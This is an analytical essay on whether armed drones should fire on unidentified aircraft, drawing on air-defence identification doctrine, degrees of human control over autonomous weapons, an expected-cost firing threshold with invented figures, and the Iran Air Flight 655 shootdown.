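# Should armed drones fire on unidentified aircraft? Human control, autonomous targeting and the risk to medical and civilian flights

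## How a decision to fire on an aircraft is made

Armed drones are aircraft that carry weapons but no crew. Air forces have used them mostly against targets on the ground and are now testing models that can attack other aircraft. Suppose one of these newer models is patrolling near a front line, and the data link to its operator keeps fading. Its radar detects an aircraft 80 kilometres away. The two are closing at 1,600 kilometres an hour, so they will meet in three minutes. The drone transmits a coded radio signal that friendly military aircraft are equipped to answer, but it receives no reply. The other aircraft may be an enemy fighter, a friendly jet with a faulty radio, an airliner flying around a storm, or an ambulance jet with a patient on board.

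An aircraft is unidentified until somebody establishes whether it is enemy, friendly or civilian. Some people argue that a drone should attack it before then, because the enemy may otherwise shoot first. That argument concerns one moment in a longer process, for which armed forces have written a good deal of guidance.

### From detection to firing

The steps are to detect the aircraft, track it, identify it, judge its intent, authorise an attack, fire, and assess the result. Sensors on the ground, at sea, in the air or in orbit detect the aircraft. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American manual on air defence, a detection becomes a "track" only after a computer or a person has evaluated it. A track is a digital record of one object that everyone on the network can share.

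Identifying a track means labelling it friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, which takes judgment and formal authority. The commander of the whole operation normally delegates that authority to the air commander, and it can pass further down to the officers fighting the battle. Aegis, a combat system on warships, and Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can also label tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs consider this useful when tracks arrive too fast for people to sort, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and enemy aircraft being mistaken for friendly ones.

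An aircraft's intent is harder to establish than its allegiance or type. *Counterair*, the U.S. Air Force's doctrine on fighting for control of the air, sets out three levels of identification: whether the aircraft is friend, foe or neutral, then what type it is, then what it is trying to do. Knowing the first two is not enough to establish the third. A computer can measure that an aircraft has turned towards a ship and started to descend, but a person or a piece of software still has to infer why. That inference matters because American commanders always keep the right to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

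American practice treats preparing an attack and firing as separate decisions, even when one officer has authority over both. Commit authority lets an officer prepare an attack, for instance by sending a fighter towards the aircraft or telling a missile battery to follow it on radar. Firing also requires engagement authority. The smallest units can hold engagement authority against cruise missiles and drones, but against other enemy aircraft it normally stays with the commander of an air-defence sector or someone higher, and a battery has to request permission for each track. Fighter pilots usually work under a controller, but they may run an intercept by themselves when authorised, in self-defence, or when too far away for close control. An armed drone deep in hostile airspace is in a situation more like the fighter's than the battery's.

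An order to engage can still change after launch. "Cease engagement" stops further shots at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and crews who receive it must stop even a missile in flight if the technology allows. The next step is to assess whether the missile hit, whether a second one is necessary, and whether the crew identified the target correctly, which sometimes only the wreckage can show.

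### What can identify an aircraft, and how each method fails

The Joint Chiefs distinguish positive identification, which is based on evidence about the aircraft itself, from procedural identification, which is based on whether the aircraft follows the airspace rules.

The coded question in the scene above is of the positive kind, and the system is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. One set transmits an encrypted question, and a friendly set with the right codes replies. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) makes a version called Mode 5 the standard for aircraft entering an operation, but Denmark noted in the same document that some of its air force and navy equipment did not have it yet. IFF can also fail because a set breaks or a crew loads the wrong codes. Friendly crews are sometimes ordered to switch IFF off, and the Joint Chiefs tell planners to prepare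 ways of bringing home aircraft that cannot identify themselves. NATO advises matching IFF data with at least one other source before relying on it.

Civil aircraft do not carry the encrypted military equipment. Their transponders answer ordinary radar with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control and usually the aircraft's height. A reply is useful evidence, but a transponder can lose power, a pilot can enter the wrong code, and an enemy can deliberately transmit a civil code.

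A flight plan lets a crew compare a track with a flight they expect, and an air corridor tells them where to expect civil traffic. The Joint Chiefs remind commanders that civil aircraft, including an adversary's, may use an international corridor until the responsible authority closes it and notifies pilots. A crew may fail to recognize an expected flight if the plan never reaches the battery, the flight leaves late, or bad weather pushes the pilot off the route. They may also mistake an enemy for a friend if it flies down a corridor meant for friendly aircraft. Crews may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the rules and nothing else positively identifies it. A related method, formation assessment, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association", extends the label of one aircraft to others flying near it.

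Speed and height can rule out some types of aircraft. A target flying at twice the speed of sound, for example, is not an ambulance jet. But they are seldom enough to identify an aircraft, because a fighter, an airliner and an ambulance jet can all cruise at about the same speed.

Software can sometimes identify an aircraft's type by matching its radar echoes, engine heat or radio emissions with stored patterns. NATO calls this non-cooperative identification because it needs no reply from the aircraft. Knowing the type does not establish the aircraft's nationality or purpose. Opposing air forces may fly the same fighter, and a medical helicopter may be the same model as one that carries troops, which is one reason medical aircraft have their own protective signals. Small drones are even harder to identify because, as the Joint Chiefs note, many friendly ones have no identification friend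 or foe (IFF) system and look similar or identical to the enemy's.

Where an aircraft came from is also evidence of its identity. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, noted in its 1993 report *Who Goes There* that long-range surveillance can sometimes track an enemy aircraft from take-off. This requires unbroken radar coverage, and the origin is much weaker evidence if the airfield serves both fighters and airliners.

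Crews can also call the aircraft by radio. The international emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz, exists partly for this. A reply counts as positive identification if the controller can authenticate it and it comes from the position where the radar shows the aircraft. A missing reply shows little, because the pilot may be listening to another frequency or may hear the call and not realise whom it is for.

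The remaining option is visual identification, in which a pilot flies close enough to read the aircraft's markings. NATO describes this as difficult and risky, and the U.S. Air Force considers it less practical than electronic methods, though sometimes necessary. Much modern air combat happens beyond visual range, where only sensors can detect the target. A drone could in principle send its operator an image instead, but the image may not get through if the link keeps fading.

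A missing IFF reply is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The military-history encyclopedia on Fandom calls the name IFF something of a misnomer because a valid reply identifies a friend, but a missing or invalid one leaves the question open. Some American training material in the Second World War taught radar operators to label an aircraft hostile if the IFF pulse was missing. That rule works if every friendly aircraft has a working set and the only other aircraft flying are hostile. It fails badly when airliners are present, because they don't carry the equipment and never reply. A missing reply rules out only a friend whose set is working and switched on. The relative likelihood of the other explanations doesn't change. If civilians make up nine in ten of the non-friendly aircraft in an area, they also make up about nine in ten of those that don't reply.

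The Joint Chiefs sometimes let commanders act on weaker evidence than they would like. Their example is a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, where even one getting through could be catastrophic. They leave the decision to the commander, who makes it knowing that it raises the risk of friendly fire.

### Three degrees of human control

How much a machine may do with the evidence about a target is a separate question from how good that evidence is. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person approves that particular target or group of targets. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In fully autonomous targeting, the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation with no further human action.

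American officials use different names, from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. The directive's three classes correspond to the three degrees as follows.

| Degree of human control | Class in the US directive | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific target group |
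| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and stop an attack |
| Fully autonomous targeting | Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon |

The match is approximate, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also concludes for the first two rows. A semi-autonomous weapon can find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and home in after launch on its own, as long as an operator has chosen what it attacks. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a person supervises, so an official who calls a weapon "autonomous" may not mean that it is unsupervised.

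The definition also covers weapons that contain no artificial intelligence. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines that have existed for decades. They call it the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share.

For drones that attack aircraft, the important phrase is "specific target group", which the Department of Defense illustrates with a particular flight of enemy aircraft and which excludes any general class or type of target. An operator could therefore approve an attack on four fighters that have just crossed the border, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous. But "anything that does not answer" is a general class, so a drone with that instruction would be selecting its own targets, however carefully a person had worded it.

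One machine can operate at any of the three levels, so a drone's capabilities do not show how much human control its owner is using at a given time. The directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators in the field still made the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Without supervision, the same hardware would be capable of fully autonomous targeting.

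The level of human control also determines what happens when the drone loses its communications link. With a human in the loop, the drone does not fire because no approval arrives, and the enemy may destroy it. A drone with a human on the loop fires unless somebody objects, so losing the link makes its targeting fully autonomous, even though its software hasn't changed. Designers can prevent this by making the drone break off its attack whenever it loses contact.

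### Weapons control status

Rules of engagement are a force's orders on when, where and against whom it may fire. They may, for instance, forbid shots beyond visual range. Alongside them the air-defence commander sets a weapons control status, which applies to a particular area and time and can differ from one type of weapon to another. The Joint Chiefs define three:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement.
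- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. This is the normal setting.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a proper higher authority.

These wordings date from 2017. The Joint Chiefs published a new edition of their manual in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists weapons control status among the three main tools for managing an air-defence battle. The other two are alert levels and direct orders to fire or stop.

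Weapons free comes closest to a shoot-first rule, meaning a standing instruction to fire on any aircraft not positively identified as friendly or protected. Under weapons tight, the drone in the opening scene could fire on the silent aircraft only in self-defence. Under weapons free it could attack if the rules of engagement allowed. Unlike a shoot-first rule, weapons free permits a crew to fire without instructing them to, so they can hold fire if a track seems odd. Commanders can also limit weapons free to a small zone, for example around key government buildings, and keep weapons tight or weapons hold in force elsewhere. But weapons free is looser than a shoot-first rule in one respect, because its wording exempts only friendly aircraft, and an airliner or ambulance jet is protected only by the rules of engagement and the law of war.

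Missile crews and drones follow different procedures when they lose contact. When a missile battery loses all communication with headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility and works from the last rules and status received. The Joint Chiefs call this "autonomous operations", although people are still at the console. NATO expects an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link to fly a preset route, which may mean circling while it tries to reconnect, diverting to another airfield, or going home. Under a shoot-first rule, the drone would instead keep operating under its last instructions, as the battery does, but without a crew, and nobody could withdraw its permission to fire until the link came back.

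## The argument for firing first, and when it holds

Supporters of a shoot-first rule point first to how little time there is to decide. In the earlier example, the drone with the fading link is 80 kilometres from a silent aircraft and closing at 1,600 kilometres an hour. If the other aircraft is a fighter with missiles that reach 70 kilometres, the drone has about 22 seconds before the fighter can fire at it. In that time an operator would have to study the track, check it against flight plans and send back a decision.

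### The case at its strongest

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the U.S. Air Force from 2021 to 2025, told a defence forum in December 2023 that "if the human is in the loop, you will lose," according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Kendall accepted that people could watch the machine, but thought that a side whose supervisors tried to intervene would also lose, because people act much more slowly than software.

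The radio link adds to the problem. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) describes Russian forces consistently disrupting drone control links in Ukraine, in a contest where a technique that works one week may be obsolete the next. A drone that radios for permission may also reveal itself, even if nobody jams the link. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* points out that maintaining a link may conflict with the radio silence an aircraft needs to enter hostile airspace unnoticed.

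The argument also depends on who else is flying. In *Cutting the Cord*, a paper for the Air War College, U.S. Air Force officer Trsek (2014) argues that air combat suits autonomous weapons because it is a comparatively "sterile" environment. Fighters patrol a set area and look for well-defined targets, and their pilots already fire from 20 or 30 miles away on electronic evidence alone. If the authorities have also told civilians to leave, a supporter of firing first can argue that nearly everything still in the air is military and that a friendly aircraft would have answered.

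Finally, if drones always wait for proof, enemy pilots can learn to stay silent and take the first shot every time. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), Kendall predicted that less scrupulous rivals would field weapons without regard to collateral damage and would relax their limits further as the fighting got harder. A force that loses its drones by waiting may next lose the crewed aircraft behind them, and eventually the people it was defending.

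The case for firing first combines two claims: that a machine should be able to fire without waiting for a person, and that it should fire without knowing what the target is. Kendall and Trsek argue only for the first. Kendall said in 2024 that the Air Force still had to decide how certain it must be of a threat before committing a weapon. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said commanders should hand over the decision only if they are confident that the AI decides better than a person. Trsek wants commanders to program a required level of confidence into the drone, which would hold fire below that level. Software can apply a strict standard as quickly as a lax one, so the need for speed does not determine how strict the standard should be.

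### How sure the drone has to be

That depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, C the cost of destroying an innocent aircraft, and H the expected cost of sparing a hostile one. Firing is a mistake if the aircraft is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Holding fire is a mistake if the aircraft is hostile, so its expected cost is p × H. Firing is the cheaper choice when

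p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

If destroying an innocent aircraft and sparing an enemy are equally bad, the drone should fire whenever the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. If destroying an innocent aircraft is 20 times as bad, the probability that the aircraft is hostile has to exceed 20/21, or about 95%. If sparing an enemy is ten times as bad, the probability only has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

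Researchers who study medical decisions have long used the same formula to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although few doctors have adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the derivation, with the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of C and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of H. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the classic version works only if the probability and the outcomes are independent of each other. The equivalent error in air defence would be to judge an aircraft more likely to be hostile because an attack would be so terrible, which counts the severity of the attack in p when H already includes it.

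No instrument can measure C and H, and commanders may reasonably disagree about them. But any firing rule, even an unwritten one, implies a ratio between them. A force that sets its threshold for firing at a 50% chance that the aircraft is hostile is treating the death of an innocent crew and the escape of an enemy as equally bad.

### An invented example

Suppose a drone's radar picks up 200 unidentified aircraft, 10 of them hostile (all figures in this example are made up). The other 190 are airliners, private aircraft, ambulance flights and friendly jets with faulty radios. A sensor flags 95% of the hostile aircraft as hostile, but also 5% of the others.

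On average, the sensor flags 9.5 of the 10 hostile aircraft (95%) and 9.5 of the 190 others (5%), so a flagged aircraft is only 50% likely to be hostile. If C is 20 times H, firing requires a probability of being hostile above 95%, so the drone should hold fire.

Holding fire on everything causes a total harm of 10H, because ten hostile aircraft get through. Firing on every flagged contact causes 190.5H, nearly all of it from firing on innocent aircraft. A pure shoot-first rule, under which the drone fires on all 200, causes 3,800H.

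The result changes as the share of hostile aircraft rises:

| Hostile contacts out of 200 | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile | Fire on it if C = 20H? (needs 95.2%) | Fire on it if C = 2H? (needs 66.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | No | No |
| 40 | 83% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 95.0% | No, just short | Yes |
| 120 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 180 | 99% | Yes | Yes |

If C is 20H, firing on the contacts the sensor flags is better than holding fire once at least 103 of the 200 are hostile. Firing on every unidentified contact, with no further evidence, is better only when at least 191 are hostile, or at least 134 if C is 2H.

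The closest military work to this calculation is Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. It combined evidence from IFF, visual observation, automatic recognition of aircraft types and a shared track network. Its error rates and penalties for mistakes were also invented, and it counted neutral aircraft as friends. When friends made up 90% of the unknown aircraft, the policy with the lowest penalty declared only 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile.

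When Ralston raised the share of friendly aircraft to 99%, never firing gave the lowest expected loss. Even if all four sources indicated an enemy, the aircraft would have been only about 73% likely to be hostile, and the assumed losses justified firing only at 90% or above. Ralston thought this could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, once few enemy aircraft were still flying. A drone that has lost its link may therefore still be following a rule that made sense at the start of the war but has since become badly wrong.

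People misjudge the share of hostile aircraft too. At Gela in Sicily in 1943, Allied gunners on ships and ashore fired on their own transport aircraft, which were showing the correct amber recognition lights. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) quotes General Eisenhower as explaining that two days of air attacks had conditioned the gunners to shoot on sight. The transports arrived just after a German raid, and minutes earlier the gunners could reasonably have assumed that an approaching aircraft was German.

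The way software calculates the probability can also make it wrong. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) gives the example of a patient who sees two doctors. One is 99% sure of a migraine and the other is 99% sure of an allergy, and each allows a 1% chance of a stroke. Two standard ways of combining evidence give a stroke a probability of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor ruled out. Farrell's preferred method assigns almost all the probability to something that neither doctor considered. Drone software that can identify only fighters, bombers and airliners could similarly give a very high probability to one of those types when the aircraft is none of them.

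Farrell, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also describes how a correct identification can become attached to the wrong aircraft. If an enemy aircraft and a civilian one fly close together and then separate, the radar may no longer show which is which. The system then has to treat both identities as uncertain until it gets new evidence about one of them. A drone that relied on the old identification could be 99% confident it was firing at the enemy and destroy the civilian aircraft instead.

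### The value of one more look

The argument so far has given the drone only two choices, but it can often look again by waiting for another radar sweep, querying a second aircraft's sensors or turning to get a better angle. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), worked out when a doctor should order another test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above an upper one. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

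The flagged contact described earlier has a 50% chance of being hostile. If C is still 20H, a second sensor exactly as good as the first would not change the drone's decision to hold fire, even if its errors were independent. A second flag would raise the probability that the contact is hostile to 95.0%, just short of the 95.2% required to fire.

Now suppose that the second sensor also catches 95% of hostile aircraft but wrongly flags only 1% of the others. If it flags the aircraft too, the probability that the aircraft is hostile rises to 99% and the drone can fire. The average loss per contact is 10H for firing straight after the first flag, 0.5H for holding fire, and 0.125H for looking again and firing only if the second sensor agrees. Under the formulas in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, a paper on medical testing, this second look is worth taking whenever p is between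 about 17% and 99.7%, provided that looking itself adds no loss. Any loss from looking narrows the range from both ends.

In the air, the main drawback of a second look is delay. In the opening scene, 20 more seconds would bring the two aircraft about nine kilometres closer, and a hostile one might fire in that time. Even so, with these numbers, taking a second look is better than holding fire unless a hostile aircraft has more than a 79% chance of striking during the delay. Above 79%, holding fire is better, because the second look would come too late to stop most hostile aircraft but would still carry a small risk of shooting down an innocent one. Firing at once is much the worst choice however dangerous the delay. Urgency doesn't make the contact any more likely to be hostile, and the drone may do better to turn away.

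The risk of delay can justify firing at once when C and H are closer together. Suppose 40 of the 200 contacts are hostile and C is only twice H. A flagged contact is then 83% likely to be hostile, which is above the 67% threshold. A second look is still the best choice if a hostile aircraft has less than about a 39% chance of striking first. Above that, the drone should fire immediately. The argument for firing first is soundest in this form, which requires a high share of hostile aircraft, a fairly low C relative to H, and a real likelihood that the enemy will fire within seconds.

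Some of the work of identifying aircraft can happen before the drone takes off. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, studied how American and allied forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties from 2009. One measure was to use surveillance before an operation to learn what normal civilian activity looked like. CNA found that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. The study covered ground combat, but the equivalent for a drone would be an up-to-date record of expected flights, which would add no delay once a contact appears.

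CNA's study also gives reason to doubt that a human check solves the problem. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, where people made the decisions. A second check by a tired or frightened operator may be less reliable than one by a good sensor.

### Drones without crews, shared errors and decoys

A drone has no crew to lose, which lowers H. In a journal of the U.S. Air Force's Air University, Brown et al. describe relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that can absorb risk "through attrition or distraction", which is part of their appeal. A force that bought drones because it could accept losing them has a weak case for shooting down an unidentified aircraft to save one. If destroying an airliner is 1,000 times as bad as losing a drone, firing is justified only if the aircraft is more than 99.9% likely to be hostile. Trsek supports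 autonomous weapons but doubts that saving a drone or two would justify the political damage from a mistake in airspace that civil and military aircraft share.

H rises again if the drone is protecting somebody, for example when it is escorting a crewed fighter or tanker, or is the last defence between a bomber and a city. The relevant loss is then whatever the hostile aircraft would destroy after getting past the drone, multiplied by the chance that nothing else would stop it. So commanders should set rules for each mission rather than one rule for the whole fleet.

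Drones running the same software also make the same mistakes. Brown et al. list uniform skill among the attractions, but Trsek acknowledges that an error in how programmers encode the rules of engagement could have widespread effects. If the software misidentifies a certain turboprop as a bomber, every drone that meets one may fire on it, perhaps on the same night, before anyone has examined the first wreck.

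Shared software also makes a second drone's check less useful. Ralston found that adding three mediocre sensors to the original four cut the share of friends declared hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, with half of the enemies declared hostile in both cases. That result depends on Ralston's assumption that the sensors' errors were independent. In the invented example, an independent second flag from an equally good sensor raises the probability from 50% to 95%. If a second drone applies the same flawed software to the same kind of data, its agreement may add nothing, leaving the probability at 50%. An operator who sees two drones agree could easily assume it is 95%.

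People can also share errors, as the gunners at Gela did. With software, at least, one correction can fix all the drones, if somebody notices the fault and they can receive the update.

An enemy can exploit either policy. The obvious way to exploit a shoot-first rule is to send decoys, cheap aircraft that look like valuable ones on radar. A drone with four missiles that fires on everything unidentified will have none left after four decoys, and each launch may reveal its position. The enemy could also try to draw the drone's fire onto an innocent aircraft, for instance by flying close behind an airliner. Trsek expects enemies to amplify such errors, or their consequences, when it suits their military or political aims. Shooting down an airliner could hurt the side that fired more than losing several drones would.

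An enemy can exploit restraint by disguising a military aircraft as a civilian one, for example by transmitting a civil transponder code or following an airliner's route. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022), published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL), permits ruses of war but bans military aircraft from posing as civilian, neutral or exempt aircraft, which include medical aircraft. It is therefore normally lawful to use a decoy that imitates a fighter, but not to disguise a bomber as an airliner. Some enemies will break the ban, and a force that expects this should raise its estimate of p for aircraft that appear civilian, by an amount that depends on how common such disguises are. If one apparent airliner in a thousand is a disguised bomber, firing on all of them destroys 999 real airliners to stop one bomber.

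### Incoming missiles and exclusion zones

The case for firing without a positive identification is strongest against missiles. A ballistic missile falling towards a city follows a path that no airliner could fly, so p is close to 100%. Nobody is on board, so C is little more than the price of the interceptor, while H may be hundreds of lives. Patriot and Aegis have long had fully automatic modes for threats that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, according to Breaking Defense. The justification depends on the object being a missile, because a system that mistakes a jet for one will fire on the jet's crew under the same rule.

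Swarms of small attack drones come fairly close to this case, since a mistaken shot usually destroys another uncrewed machine. If an aircraft has just launched a missile at an armed drone, that attack is evidence of hostility, so the drone can defend itself without a shoot-first rule.

CNA suggests introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and asks whether different standards should apply when the weapon is defending people. It counts air defence among the easier environments. That seems right for defence against missiles, but much less so in airspace that airliners still use.

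Declaring an exclusion zone is the usual way to make airspace look like one of the easier cases for firing first. Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Kizilelma combat drone, plans for it to intercept aircraft autonomously in designated airspace. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) suggests this may mean free-fire zones, where anything in the air is an allowable target.

A zone can make an unidentified contact more likely to be hostile. Suppose it keeps out 95% of the 190 other aircraft in the invented example. That leaves 9.5 of them alongside the 10 hostile ones, so an unidentified contact is 51% likely to be hostile. If the sensor flags it, the probability rises to 95.2%, exactly the break-even point when C is 20 times H. Even with a zone this effective, firing on flagged contacts is no better than holding fire, and firing on every unidentified contact is still a serious mistake.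 To justify firing on every contact, the zone would have to leave fewer than one innocent aircraft for every 20 hostile ones.

The aircraft that remain may also be harder to identify than the ones that left. A crew might enter a closed zone because the warning never reached them, their navigation failed, or they were carrying a patient who could not wait. Some of these aircraft will have faulty radios or be far from any filed route, and a sensor that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary traffic could well flag a higher share of them.

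Legally, an aircraft's presence in a zone does not prove its identity either. Under the San Remo Manual, which covers war at sea, the same law applies inside a zone as outside it, and a force that declares one keeps its legal duties. The force must announce the zone's location and duration, and in some circumstances must provide safe passage for neutral aircraft. Civil aircraft should avoid areas of dangerous military activity, but if one enters, military forces should use all available means to identify and warn it, including transponder codes, radio calls, flight plans and interception.

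## Iran Air Flight 655, 1988: a crew with good data that misread it

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft that had flown towards it over the Strait of Hormuz without answering radio warnings. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. It was an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

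The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner's position, altitude and transponder code second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's testimony. It is usually called the Fogarty report, after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.

### The fight on the surface

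Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 Iraq hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

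The rules still required positive identification before a ship fired on an aircraft, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But a separate order, which the Fogarty report quotes, required ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The order didn't tell ships to fire, but it meant that every airliner leaving Iran was presumed to be an enemy until evidence cleared it.

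About half an hour before the airliner took off, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Seven minutes later, one of the cruiser's two guns jammed. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the room where the crew were directing the battle.

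### From take-off to missile launch

Flight 655 was due to leave Bandar Abbas at 09:50 but took off at 10:17. The distances and heights below come from the ship's recordings and the warnings it transmitted.

| Local time | The airliner | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Takes off 87 km away | Radar detects it and an operator labels it an assumed enemy |
| 10:19 | 74 km away at 4,000 feet | The crew send the first warning |
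| 10:20 | 63 km away at 6,200 feet | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 52 km away at 7,000 feet | The ship asks to fire at 37 km; one officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 37 km away at 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 28 km away at 11,000 feet | Crew members report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | About 22 km away at 12,400 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
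| 10:24:22 | 19 km away at 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 15 km away at 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The crew had just over seven minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds from first hearing of a possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

A human was in the loop throughout. Rogers asked the admiral commanding the task force for permission to fire, and the admiral agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. But the admiral had no live data link and could not check what the ship told him, so his approval added no new evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

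The F-14 report came from a radio reply attributed to the wrong aircraft. Civil and military aircraft can both answer radar in what the Navy calls Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. The supervisor's display briefly showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the display's listening window did not follow the target automatically, and the supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only a Mode III code, 6760, for the airliner.

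The supervisor also checked the airline schedule. Five days earlier, ships in the Gulf had received a timetable that listed Flight 655 on Sundays, but the flight was 27 minutes late. When another officer stood up and suggested that the plane was a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the suggestion.

On an ordinary day that would have been a good guess. Fogarty lists ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas for that Sunday, under six flight numbers. F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from there, and in early June pairs of Iranian fighters had flown roughly two patrols a day. But a gunfight changes those odds. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airport during a battle with the US Navy that April, so the crew had some reason to expect them again.

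### Warnings that the pilot may never have heard

The warnings went out on a military and a civil emergency frequency. The airliner's crew could receive only the civil one, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civil one, and thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to either. The pilot was busy climbing away from the airport and had to talk to two air traffic control centres.

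A pilot who did hear the warnings might not have known whom they were for. Most addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave a course, speed and height. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flight, found in its own inquiry that only one request was specifically coded for the airliner, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. That was probably the last civil warning, which included the airliner's transponder code. Another frigate, USS Sides, sent that warning in the final minute before Rogers turned the key.

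Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai followed an American warship's instruction to turn and nearly hit another civil aircraft.

Better evidence was available on a different radio channel, where the pilot made a routine position report to air traffic control at about 10:24. ICAO found that the Vincennes had no way to hear such conversations. American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civil band, which they kept on the emergency frequency. Fogarty noted that changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

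### How a climb became a descent

Rogers heard correct altitudes until the airliner was about 28 kilometres away. Then a petty officer who coordinated information about air tracks began to call out that it was descending and speeding up. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The first of these reports reached Rogers 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude. It appeared as a number on a small display at each console, including one directly in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser. The adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

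Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the recordings and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he may unconsciously have distorted new information to fit. Stress, fatigue and concentration on the gunboats would have made this more likely. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed and nobody could test it. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that in the excitement the petty officer confused the altitude with the range, which really was falling.

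Three others on watch supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently, and their memories are weak evidence. One air controller remembered a height of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that height as it fell into the sea, about half a minute after the missile hit.

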